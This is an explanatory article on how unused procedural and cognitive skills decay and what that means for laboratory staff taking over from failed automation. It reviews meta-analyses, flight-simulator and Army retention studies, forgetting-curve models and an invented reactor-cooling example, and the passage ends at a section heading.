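# Skill Decay and Keeping Staff Able to Take Over from Failed Laboratory Automation

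## Skill decay and taking over by hand: the basic ideas

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill after a period without use. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, when investigators taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and then measured what they could still do (Tatel, 2023, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*). Armed forces and hospitals have since taken a strong interest in it, because both train people in procedures that they may not need for a long time and must then perform well.

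Automation creates the same situation in new places, with a machine doing the routine work and people stepping in when it fails. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out most experimental steps, and in a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments. Both still need people for what Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation*, call "care": translating an experiment into instructions that the machines can execute, restocking, cleaning up, watching the state of the system, and dealing with errors and unexpected conditions. They propose a design for automating care as well, but concede that existing systems have almost no such ability and rely on human staff.

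In this invented example, a robotic synthesis line is making a chemical intermediate in a two-litre glass vessel. A pump slowly adds a reactive reagent while a stirrer mixes the contents. The reaction gives off heat, so a circulator pushes coolant through a jacket around the vessel. Halfway through the addition, the robot arm hits a rack, and the control software stops every device on the line, including the stirrer and the circulator. Some of the reagent in the vessel has not yet reacted. The chemist on duty used to do this addition by hand and was good at it, but last did it a year ago, in the week before the line took over.

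The chemistry is ordinary, and the British safety regulator HSE lists cooling failure and loss of agitation (stirring) among the faults to consider when working out the worst case for a batch reactor. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, a review of accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated, counts poor operating procedures, including training and human factors, among the main causes. Those accidents were major, but a two-litre vessel holds far less energy than a production reactor and sheds heat faster for its size, so a laboratory accident is more likely to ruin a batch or injure a chemist than to wreck a building.

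### Four tasks in one failure

Taking over may require the chemist to notice the fault, diagnose it, make the process safe, and continue the work by hand. A person may be able to do one of these tasks but not another.

The crashed arm is easy to notice, but the stopped circulator is easier to miss. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, but then it is unclear who would notice a failed alarm. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If the circulator had been wearing out for a week and the controller had compensated by running it harder, the temperature trace would have stayed flat until the controller could no longer compensate.

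To diagnose a fault, the chemist needs to know how the process behaves and what it is doing now. The chemist may still know a lot about how it behaves, but getting a sense of its current state takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants manually would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called over to a stopped robot hasn't had that time. A wrong diagnosis can do harm here, since unreacted reagent that has settled in a layer may react all at once if the chemist switches the stirrer back on.

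In most laboratories, making the process safe means a safe stop, which brings the failed process to a harmless state without completing it. HSE lists emergency cooling, quench systems and reaction inhibition among the protective measures for reactors, and links the choice of measure to the time available to act. Bainbridge advised shutting processes down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. Processes that cannot just stop are harder to handle because somebody must keep them stable, and the standard example is an aircraft in the air. A research laboratory has an advantage over a pilot because it can usually throw the batch away.

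Manual reversion means people taking over by hand a task that automation normally performs. Continuing the work is the most demanding kind. Pouring in a quench by hand is also manual reversion, but it is a much shorter task. To save the batch, the chemist has to restore cooling and then add the remaining reagent at a rate that keeps the temperature within a narrow band. According to Bainbridge, an operator who is out of practice at this sort of control gets the timing and size of each adjustment wrong, so the process swings around its target, and the operator then cannot tell whether a bad reading comes from an equipment fault or from a clumsy correction a minute earlier.

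Nuclear regulators break human actions down in a similar way. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating how often people fail at a critical action. The method separates detection (noticing cues), understanding (making sense of them), decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams when more than one is involved. The action fails if any function it requires fails. If the chemist had a 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) of getting each of the first four right, and the four were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent.

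The method then adds a term for time. If P_c is the probability of a failure in any of the functions, and P_t is the probability that the action takes longer than the situation allows, the overall probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

With P_c at 0.34 and P_t at 0.2, P is about 0.47. A year without practice can plausibly raise both P_c and P_t, because a rusty chemist makes more mistakes and works more slowly even when making none. Splitting P into these two terms works well enough for laboratories as well as reactor control rooms, but the regulator's error probabilities do not carry over, because they depend on the training, procedures and equipment of the people whose errors were used to estimate them.

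### Procedural and cognitive skill

A procedural skill is a learned action that a person has to perform with the body. Under Tatel's strict definition, reciting a recipe doesn't count, and neither does picking the right answer in a multiple-choice test, because a person can do both without being able to cook the dish. Most skilled work requires knowing the steps, but that knowledge is often not enough to do the work. A chemist who writes out the quench procedure without a mistake has shown knowledge of it, but somebody has to watch the chemist try it to find out whether they can do it quickly, in gloves, with the temperature climbing.

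A cognitive skill is the mental part of a task, such as recalling the steps, keeping track of progress and diagnosing faults. Most real work mixes cognitive and procedural skills. In the manual addition, opening the tap by the right amount is procedural, while remembering to check the temperature before each portion is cognitive. The two kinds of skill may fade at different rates. Tatel pooled only studies in which people performed a motor task, so its figures apply much more directly to handling the reagent than to diagnosing a fault from a screen.

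### Measuring what remains

The retention interval is the time between the last practice of a skill and the test of what remains. For the chemist, the interval is one year and the test is having to take over when the automation fails. Researchers use intervals of that length too, as in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, though under calmer conditions. Because a test also gives the person some practice, the first attempt after the gap is the one that shows how much skill was retained. A chemist who fumbles the first portion and adds the fifth smoothly has relearned something in between, but too late if the first portion was the dangerous one.

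Researchers compare losses across tasks using an effect size, d, which is the difference between two average scores expressed in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In an invented example, technicians average 80 points out of 100 at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10. After a year without practice, they average 70, a drop of one standard deviation.

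d = (80 − 70) / 10 = 1.0

If the same technicians needed 12 minutes for the task at first, with a standard deviation of 3, and 15 minutes a year later, that loss is also d = 1.0, even though one measure is in points and the other in minutes. This common unit lets *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pool results from 457 reports, covering very different tasks, and report an average accuracy loss of 0.08 standard deviations per month without use.

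The size of d depends on how much the technicians' scores vary, as well as on how much skill they lose. If their scores had been closer together at the start, with a standard deviation of 5, the same ten-point drop would have given d = 2.0. d also doesn't show whether the loss is dangerous, because that depends on the lowest score that is still acceptable. Suppose the limit is 60 points and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both tests. About 2 per cent of the technicians fall below the limit at the end of training, and about 16 per cent do a year later. The average technician is still ten points above the limit, but the chance that the person on duty is below it has risen about sevenfold.

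### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about industrial process control and flight decks, and most later writing on the subject starts from it. Designers automate a process partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with those they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty of stepping in when the automation fails. These remaining tasks are rare and hard. When a takeover becomes necessary, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But the automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge from memory less efficiently when they seldom need it. An operator who has spent years watching screens may therefore perform like a beginner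 when taking over. The most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may thus require the greatest investment in training.

Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies and found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. However, Bainbridge did not report measurements of skill decay in automated plants, so experiments and field studies have to test whether automation erodes skill as predicted. In laboratories, the argument applies most strongly when a process continues while the operator thinks, as in the half-finished synthesis. It applies less when a robot stops while moving stable, dry samples between racks, because the person taking over has time to read the manual first.

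### Skills lost and skills never learned

Now suppose the line had stopped one shift later, when the person on duty was a chemist hired after the robots arrived who had never done the addition by hand. The two people might perform equally badly, but only the first has a decayed skill. The second has never practiced the task, so there is no retention interval and no rate of decay applies.

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Writers on medicine have since given separate names to losing a skill and never gaining it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reserve "deskilling" for the loss of competence that a doctor once had. They use "upskilling inhibition" for the other problem, in which trainees who lean on AI miss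 the difficult cases through which they would have become competent. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", a term it credits to Berzin and Topol, and adds "mis-skilling" for people who pick up wrong habits from faulty AI output.

A refresher, meaning practice given after initial training to restore or preserve a skill, can help the first chemist, but the second needs the initial training. A laboratory that tests its staff only once cannot tell the two apart, because both may score poorly. It needs a record of how each person performed when they were last in practice. In the first years after the robots arrive, most of the staff have skills to lose. As those people leave, the problem becomes staff who never learned the skills.

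The most direct statement of the worry for self-driving laboratories treats losing skills and never learning them as one problem. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) define deskilling as the gradual erosion of hands-on experimental expertise among researchers, especially those early in their careers, as automated systems take over the physical and cognitive tasks of the laboratory. They worry most about young researchers. Experienced scientists can still draw on years of manual work, but people who start their careers in self-driving laboratories may never develop tacit knowledge such as how a pipette "feels" when something is off, or when to distrust an automated result. They add that even experienced scientists will lose these skills in time, which is the only part of their concern that counts as decay in the stricter sense.

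The article by da Silva and colleagues is an opinion piece and states that it contains no new data. Its main example is A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose team announced 41 new inorganic compounds in 2023. Outside chemists reanalysed the results and disputed that the compounds were new, and *Nature* eventually published a correction. The episode is good evidence that automated results need expert checking, but no robot had stopped and nobody had to take over by hand, so it does not show whether A-Lab's own staff had lost any manual skill. In medicine, Natali and colleagues also find a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling. Da Silva and colleagues report neither of the studies needed to test the prediction about experienced researchers and the worry about young scientists. The first would examine the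 same researchers at the bench before the robots arrive and again some years later, and the second would compare young scientists who trained by hand with those who did not.

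## How fast unused skills decay

Researchers measure skill decay by training people on a task, keeping them away from it for a set time and then retesting them. The loss is the difference between the last training score and the first retest score. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes a large example. Experimenters gave 465 male undergraduates either one hour or eight hours of practice at a tracking task, which meant working a control to keep a drifting marker on target. They retested the students after a day, a month, six months, a year or two years. Students who had been away longer kept less of the skill. The eight-hour group spent more time on target than the one-hour group, but the two groups performed alike after two years.

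Experiments like this are slow and hard to run. Ideally, each interval has its own group of people, because a test at one month is also practice for a test at six months. Participants must avoid the task for the whole interval and then return to be tested. Most researchers have settled for gaps of days or weeks, so any estimate for a gap of a year is less reliable.

### The pooled estimates

The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, published by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, combined 189 data points from 53 articles. It converted each result to an effect size and averaged them, giving larger studies more weight. According to Tatel's summary, the average loss was 0.01 standard deviations when people were retested within a day and 1.4 when they were retested after a year or more.

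The loss did not grow steadily between those two ends. Tatel repeated the analysis on studies published up to 1998, keeping only tasks in which people performed a physical action. The table compares Tatel's accuracy results with the original ones. Losses are in standard deviations, with the number of data points in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel's repeat, accuracy of physical skills |
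|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | gain of 0.02 (3) | left out |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Tatel gives both 1.40 and 1.27 for the longest gaps in the 1998 analysis, and whichever figure is right, the estimate rests on very few data points. The middle rows cannot describe any single skill, because nobody loses 1.5 standard deviations in two weeks and then recovers half of that without practice. The rows cover different tasks. In both columns, people who go six months or more without practice lose, on average, at least one standard deviation.

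The results differ most for the first week, where the original loss is about eight times that in the repeat. Tatel suggests that the tasks were different. Arthur and colleagues had included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may well forget within days, whereas the repeat left out anything without a real physical component. Speed also fell by only 0.12 in the first week, so scoring it separately from accuracy cannot explain the difference. Tatel's explanation is plausible but unproven, because Tatel also searched other databases and ended up with more data points. If it holds for laboratories, a technician would lose very little bench skill over a week's holiday, though perhaps more of their memory for an arbitrary list of settings.

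Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, who supervised the dissertation, published the full analysis in 2025 as *Procedural skill retention and decay*. It covers 1,344 effect sizes (the dissertation counts 1,352) from 457 reports, selected from 20,379 candidates. They treated time as a continuous quantity, rather than sorting studies into unequal bins, and fitted a line through the results, a method called meta-regression. By this estimate, accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, as mentioned earlier, and speed and scores that mix the two each fall by 0.06. People had lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

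### Working through the accuracy equation

The regression tables are in Tatel's dissertation. For accuracy, the fitted line is

predicted change = −0.25 − 0.08 × months

in standard deviations. To show how much of the training survives, Tatel set this loss against the average improvement in accuracy during training, which was 1.49 standard deviations. For a chemist who last did a manual addition a year ago, the calculation runs:

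−0.25 − 0.08 × 12 = −1.21

1.49 − 1.21 = 0.28

0.28 / 1.49 = 19 per cent

The next table gives the same sum for three gaps, with Tatel's figures for the other two kinds of score.

| Months without use | Predicted change in accuracy | Training gain left | Share left, accuracy | Share left, speed | Share left, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.49 | 1.00 | 67% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | −0.73 | 0.76 | 51% | 72% | 61% |
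| 12 | −1.21 | 0.28 | 19% | 52% | 46% |

Tatel's own accuracy figures are 68, 52 and 20 per cent because the dissertation uses the unrounded slope. By the rounded equation, the whole gain is lost after about 15 months. Losing one standard deviation takes a little over nine months and would move someone from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

These percentages are approximate. The gain of 1.49 is an average over 560 effect sizes and the loss comes from 829, so the two do not describe quite the same people doing the same tasks. The average training gain was also larger for speed (1.89) and for mixed scores (2.47), which Tatel attributes mainly to differences between the tasks. Speed seems to last longer partly because people gained more of it in training, so a given loss is a smaller share of the gain.

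The first number in the equation is also odd, because it gives a predicted loss of a quarter of a standard deviation at zero months. Real losses must start at zero, so the line probably misses a steep drop in the first days or weeks.

### How much weight the rate can bear

Tatel's main analysis drew on 493 retention intervals. Of these, 28 per cent were two days or shorter and 44 per cent were under a week. Only 29 exceeded six months, and 14 of those exceeded a year. Tatel left out two studies with gaps of five and ten years because such distant points would have changed the slope of the line. The longest remaining gap was two years, so the equation has no data behind it beyond that point and little between one and two years.

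Time away was also a weak predictor. It accounted for 13.8 per cent of the variation in accuracy losses between studies, about 15 per cent for mixed scores and less than 5 per cent for speed. An estimated 83 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy losses (the I² statistic) came from true differences between studies rather than the luck of small samples. These true differences had a standard deviation of 0.65, which is as much as the line predicts for five months of disuse. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of studies with a one-year gap would have a true loss between 0.56 and 1.86, and about three in a hundred would have none. The kind of task and occasional chances to practise during the gap account for some of this spread.

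Tatel also compared published studies with theses, technical reports and conference papers. In this unpublished material, accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.09 standard deviations a month, a difference as large as the overall rate of decline. Yet the average loss was larger than in the published studies (0.53 against 0.35). Tatel concluded that publication bias had probably not changed the results much. That may be right for the average loss, but it is less reassuring about the rate of decline, because the unpublished studies seem to show a bigger early drop and then little further decline.

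The rate of 0.08 a month was also not measured in experienced laboratory staff. Many of the participants were beginners who had trained for hours or days, and Tatel notes that few people reach effortless, automatic performance during training. A chemist who did an addition by hand every week for five years has had far more practice and may lose the skill more slowly. The tracking experiment in MITRE's review shows that extra practice does not always protect a skill for two years, but eight hours is still very little practice compared with what a job provides.

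### A straight line and curved losses

Tatel reports that procedural skills decline in a straight line over time, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. Curves fitted speed and mixed scores no better than a line did. They fitted accuracy scores better, but Tatel rejected them as implausible and kept the line because the curves turned upwards at some point, which would mean that people regained skill without practising.

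A straight line fitted across studies is weak evidence of how one person's skill declines over time. Most studies contribute a result for one task at one or two intervals, so the line joins different tasks and different people. In an invented example, three skills each decline during the first month and then stay level. One team tests pipetting after one month and finds a drop of 0.33 standard deviations, another tests microscope alignment after six months and finds a drop of 0.73, and a third tests manual addition after twelve months and finds a drop of 1.21. The three results lie exactly on Tatel's accuracy line, even though none of the skills declined after the first month.

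This can only happen if the studies with long gaps involve skills that decay more. Nobody has shown that they do, but task type and gap length are correlated in this literature. More than half of the mixed-score results, most of them from medical and dental tasks, came from gaps of over a month, compared with about a quarter of the speed results.

Testing one skill at several intervals shows the shape of its decay curve. *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020) reports such a test at Delft University of Technology. The researchers taught 38 beginners to control the pitch and roll of a simulated airliner with a sidestick. The aircraft was flying close to a stall, which made it hard to hold steady. Each person flew 100 runs of 90 seconds, spread over four days. The researchers then divided them into three groups of similar ability and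 retested one group after two months, one after three and one after six.

All three groups had got worse. The average error had grown by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 degrees in roll, from about 1.3 and 1.8 degrees at the end of training. But people who had been away for six months were not significantly worse than those away for two. Wijlens and colleagues took this as a sign that the skill fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

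The Delft researchers had expected the opposite. Two earlier experiments with comparable flying tasks had found that skills held up well for a while and then declined faster and faster. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, the Delft study could easily have missed a real difference between two and six months, so it is not strong enough to overturn those results. The researchers recommend that future studies use at least twice as many people per group and test gaps from hours to several years. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* (Wijlens, 2019) reaches the same conclusion about the curve, but it draws on the same 38 people, so it is not independent confirmation.

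In roll, the beginners had cut their average error from about 6.4 degrees to 1.8, so a setback of 0.58 degrees erased roughly an eighth of what they had learned. In pitch, they lost about a twentieth. Tatel's equation predicts a loss of about half the gain at six months. Studies scatter widely around the equation's line, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show how far off the average rate can be for a particular skill. Retention also varied between people, and three of the 13 who had no practice for six months still flew within the normal spread of their end-of-training performance on both axes.

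### Exponential and power curves

Psychologists have argued for over a century about the exact shape of forgetting, mostly using memory for words and similar material. Two of the main candidates are

exponential: R = R₀ × e^(−kt)

power: R = a × t^(−b)

where R is the amount retained, t is the time since learning, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. On an exponential curve, a person loses the same proportion of what is left every month. On a power curve that proportion keeps shrinking, so whatever has survived the first months goes more and more slowly.

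The choice between an exponential and a power curve matters when a laboratory uses skill loss over short gaps in practice to predict the loss over a long one. Suppose technicians keep 80 per cent of a skill after one month and 64 per cent after two. An exponential curve through those two points leaves 26 per cent after six months and 7 per cent after twelve. A power curve through the same points leaves 45 per cent after six months and 36 per cent after twelve. A laboratory that had tested its staff only in the first two months could not tell which curve to expect.

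Wixted and Ebbesen (1991), in *On the Form of Forgetting*, compared six functions of forgetting over time, including the exponential and the straight line. They used experiments on people recalling words, people recognising faces and pigeons matching a sample after a delay. The power function described all three best. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 functions to 210 published data sets. The power function was among the best four, which fitted almost equally well and all fall fast and then flatten.

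Averaging individual exponential curves can produce what looks like a power curve, as in simulations discussed in *Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011). In an invented example, half of a group loses 50 per cent of its remaining skill every month and the other half loses 10 per cent. The group average drops from 100 to 70 in the first month, a loss of 30 per cent, and to 53 in the second, a loss of 24 per cent. By the end of the year it is losing only about 10 per cent a month. The average falls more slowly over time because the fast forgetters have little skill left to lose, even though each person's own rate of loss stays the same.

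Averell and Heathcote avoided the problem by modelling each participant's memory separately, from one minute to 28 days after study. The exponential function fitted most closely, but a comparison that allowed for how easily each function can imitate the others favoured the power function, so the better data did not settle the dispute. None of this work tested manual skills, and 28 days is short by the standards of an automated laboratory. The findings apply most directly to the parts of a job that depend on recall, such as remembering the order of steps in a shutdown. For manual skills, they give some reason to expect an early drop followed by a slower decline, but they don't support using any particular formula to predict skill at twelve months.

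### Relearning and the trade between speed and accuracy

People relearn a lost skill much faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes how the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Another early investigator returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, when over 80 years old. In these early studies, people usually performed below their old standard at first, but they needed less practice to regain it than they had needed to reach it.

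This is good news for anyone planning a refresher, but it distorts measurements of decay. The Delft data show how. Wijlens and colleagues described learning with the equation

error after i runs = final error + (1 − F)^i × (starting error − final error)

where F is the share of the remaining gap that a person closes with each run. For pitch, in the group that had six months off, F was about 6 per cent during training and 23 per cent at the retest. The gap therefore took about ten runs to halve the first time and fewer than three the second time.

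According to the fitted curves, this group's error was 1.25 degrees at the end of training and 1.44 degrees when they returned, which is 15 per cent worse. By the end of the 25-run retest, it had fallen to 1.18 degrees. The average over the whole retest was about 1.2 degrees, slightly better than at the end of training, so a researcher who published only that average would have reported no loss.

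Many researchers publish only averages. Tatel used the first trial of the retest wherever researchers reported it, but often had to accept a score for a whole block or session. Ackerman and Tatel examined this problem in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), with 150 people who learned air traffic control and visual search tasks and returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results led to biased conclusions about decay, especially where people were relearning during the test. Relearning makes losses look smaller, so it probably biases the monthly rates downward.

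The trade-off between speed and accuracy can make skill decay look larger or smaller than it is. Most people can do a task faster by accepting more errors, or make fewer errors by slowing down. In a hypothetical case, a technician finishes training able to prepare a dilution series in 15 minutes with one error. A year later it takes 20 minutes, still with one error. The speed score shows a lot of decay and the accuracy score shows none. The technician may have lost skill, or may have been careful because the task felt unfamiliar, and neither score distinguishes between the two. Combining speed and accuracy into one score does not solve this, because rushing and caution can produce the same total.

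In Tatel's data, accuracy fell faster over time when experimenters had asked for speed, or for both speed and accuracy, than when they had asked for accuracy alone. Tatel doubts that the instructions changed anyone's skill and suspects that people balanced speed against accuracy differently at the retest. Across the studies that reported both measures, losses of speed and accuracy were only weakly correlated (r = 0.16).

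In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 effect sizes, people did better after a gap in practice than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 came from longer gaps. In 16 of those 122, people had become faster but less accurate, or the reverse. Tatel suspects that the rest of these apparent improvements came from relearning during the test or from unreported practice, such as medical students using a skill on a hospital placement between the two tests.

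## Which skills decay fastest

People who stop practising a complicated task tend to forget what to do next before they lose the ability to steer or aim. The best-known evidence is an experiment on instrument flying by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971; older reviews cite a 1960 report). They gave two groups five or ten training trials in a Link Trainer, an early flight simulator, and retested both after 120 days. According to *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a MITRE review of retention research, people lost more of the procedures than of tracking, the continuous adjustments that hold an aircraft on course. Emergency procedures were among the worst affected. Gawron gives the order of the losses but not their size. A 2014 study quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation described the hand-eye skills in the experiment as "surprisingly resistant to forgetting", provided that people had first learned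 them well.

Spaceflight researchers saw the same order. Sitterley and Berge had people fly a simulated launch into orbit and work through emergency procedures, then retested them after gaps of one to six months. Gawron reports that flight control got only moderately worse in the first three months, but people performed the procedures much worse after just one month, with another sharp drop at four.

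These researchers called sequences of switches and checks "procedural tasks". The label is confusing because remembering which switch comes next is a cognitive skill, whereas Tatel uses "procedural" for learned physical actions, such as steering.

The pattern has exceptions. Gawron describes an experiment in which Johnson taught people to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, and found no significant loss after 70 days. In another, twelve test pilots returned to a simulated lunar craft after gaps of only 4 to 13 weeks, and the longer the gap, the less likely they were to land it. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA, rejected the idea that there are two kinds of task. They attributed the difference mainly to how the tasks were organised. In tracking, each moment leads into the next, while the procedures in early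 experiments often ran in an arbitrary order that nobody could have worked out. On this view, people should remember a list of steps much better if its order makes sense to them.

### Why recalled steps go first

Tatel suggests that continuous skills might last because even brief training provides a lot of practice. In a single flight, for example, a pilot many times sees a needle move as the plane drifts off course and corrects the error. Tatel also suggests that people may relearn a continuous task during the first trial of the retest, which would make the skill look better preserved than it was.

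A step such as opening a vent occurs once in each run. The operator has to remember it if nothing in view prompts it, and forgetting it goes uncorrected if the omission has no visible effect.

*Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) reports which steps people forget. The researchers, working for the US Army, trained about 140 gun-crew soldiers on 22 tasks and retested them at two-month intervals. In most tasks only one or two steps caused trouble, and the soldiers could see no reason for many of these steps. When aligning a telescope with the gun barrel, they consistently forgot or miscalculated a subtraction of 2.3 mils (a mil is a small unit of angle). When reassembling the breech, they made the most mistakes with a pair of split rings that had to sit 180 degrees apart. On the machine gun, a hinge pin went on the right and a latch on the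 left, but nothing on the gun showed this.

Understanding the reason for a step can help people remember it when nothing else prompts them. To check one levelling instrument, soldiers were supposed to set one of its two scales to zero and the other to one mil, level it, then swap the settings to see whether it was still level. Many instead set both scales to zero, levelled the instrument, moved both to one and declared it faulty. They had learned the procedure by rote, so once their memory of it blurred, they could not tell that their version made no sense. Similarly, a chemist who knows that a particular quench gives off gas has a reason to remember the vent.

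The gap was even wider in an earlier part of the same project, which tested infantrymen. After two months, none of the soldiers tested could correctly name a set of vehicles, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. They still did well on some of the physical tasks, and their performance on most of those changed little between two and four months.

### Where the meta-analyses agree and clash

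The 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues and Wang's 2010 University of Oklahoma dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, both compared losses across kinds of task. Wang pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts. The table gives both studies' results, as Tatel reports them, in standard deviations lost.

| Comparison | Arthur and colleagues | Wang |
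|---|---|---|
| Mainly cognitive v. mainly physical | 1.15 v. 0.75 | 0.35 v. gain of 0.23 |
| Separate steps v. continuous control | 0.71 v. 1.04 | 0.44 v. 0.30 |
| Scored on accuracy v. on speed | 1.02 v. 0.33 | – |
| Artificial v. real-world | 0.98 v. 0.93 | – |
| Few v. many distinct actions | – | 0.50 v. 0.26 |
| Little v. much sequencing and timing | – | 0.29 v. 0.45 |
| Stable v. changing conditions | – | 0.61 v. 0.20 |

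Both analyses found that skill decays more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Their results differ on continuous control, but Arthur and colleagues distrusted their own figure because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also cognitive. The difference they found between artificial and real-world tasks is too small to be meaningful. Tatel and Ackerman's 2025 analysis, which included many more real-world tasks, found that people retained these better than artificial ones.

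Tatel and Ackerman found that people retained more complex tasks better, and Wang also found less decay in complex tasks. Wang also associated greater cognitive demand with more decay, which is compatible with these findings because cognitive demand and complexity are different properties. Cognitive demand is how much a person has to remember, work out and decide. Complexity, in the definition that both Wang and Tatel used, has three parts, which are the last three rows of the table: how many distinct actions the task contains, how closely a person must sequence and time them, and how much the conditions change along the way. A driver in traffic, for example, faces changing conditions but has little to recall.

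Within that definition, tasks with more sequencing and timing decayed more, which fits the flight experiments, but tasks with more actions decayed less, which does not. Wang's analysis included no gap longer than 180 days, so it cannot show whether these differences last beyond that.

Purely verbal tasks, such as the nonsense syllables in the 1998 analysis, account for part of the confusion. Recalling syllables is a very simple task, and Tatel suggests that people may forget simple memorised material faster than simple movements. Including such tasks would make simple tasks in general look easier to forget. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tatel and Ackerman found an advantage for complex tasks even though their data included no verbal ones. Leaving out verbal tasks also meant that they could not test Wang's finding about mainly cognitive work.

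Another likely reason is that people work harder at complex tasks. Farr argued in a 1987 review of the field that learning a complex task takes more intense processing, which leaves a more stable memory. If so, complexity protects a skill only where the training was long enough for the task's complexity.

Measured decay also depends on how researchers score a task. Meta-analyses compare average scores, whereas the Army counted the soldiers who got every step right. Four months after training, the gun crews got about 94 per cent of the steps right when packing up a collimator, an optical aiming device, but only 57 per cent of them completed the seven-step task without an error. A long procedure gives people more chances to make a mistake, so they can score well on average and still often fail to complete it correctly. The Army's measure is more useful for a quench, where omitting one step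 may be dangerous.

Accuracy also does not always decline more than speed. In the first year of their project, Rose and colleagues tested vehicle mechanics who worked with the technical manual open. After two months, the mechanics averaged less than one error per task but took much longer, because they looked up what they no longer remembered.

### Mastery, extra practice and ability

Performance at the end of training is one of the best guides to later performance. In the instrument-flying experiment, people who had ten training trials always outperformed those who had five, including on their first attempt after the gap. The ten-trial group needed more trials to regain the standard they had reached by the end of training, but that standard was higher, and they needed no more trials in proportion to their original training. Gardlin and Sitterley concluded that performance in the last training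 period was the main predictor of retention over any given gap.

Overlearning means continuing to practise after first reaching the required standard. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that it moderately improved retention (d = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87 per cent of their studies did not report enough to say how much overlearning took place. In one experiment reviewed by Gawron, students practised on a balance board, and some did twice as much practice again after reaching the standard. Four weeks later, they balanced better than those who had stopped at the standard. In a simulated space mission, people who trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as people who trained for 120.

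The Army results are less encouraging. Rose and colleagues had soldiers repeat half of their tasks until they had done each one without error three times instead of once. The extra practice seemed to help somewhat at two months, but the difference had gone by four months. Hagman had found, in *Effects of Training Task Repetition on Retention and Transfer of Maintenance Skill*, that repetition during training did improve retention in Army maintenance work, and that three repetitions worked best.

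These findings are easier to reconcile if overlearning delays forgetting without preventing it. The early experiments that Gardlin and Sitterley summarise support this, because the benefit shrank as more time passed and eventually disappeared. Two more correct performances is also very little extra training. Tatel suspects that a skill is protected once it needs little conscious attention, as when recruits have stripped a rifle over and over. Individual practice could also have hidden any benefit of the gun crews' extra training, since about half of the soldiers reported practising individually before the first retest and roughly 70 per cent did so before the second.

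Ability has a less consistent effect. Earlier Army studies had generally linked it to retention, but Rose and colleagues found no systematic relationship between soldiers' military entrance test scores and their later accuracy. Higher scorers did tend to be faster on several tasks after two months. In a balance-board experiment that Gawron describes, good balancers improved over a two-week gap while poor ones got worse. The ability measured in that experiment was almost the same as the task, which may be why it predicted retention better than a general test did.

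Little of this work followed people who had done a job for years. In *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a review for the Australian Army, Stothard and Nicholson (2001) point out that most studies examine an isolated episode of learning, and that the usual forgetting curve may not describe an expert.

### The US Army's rating method

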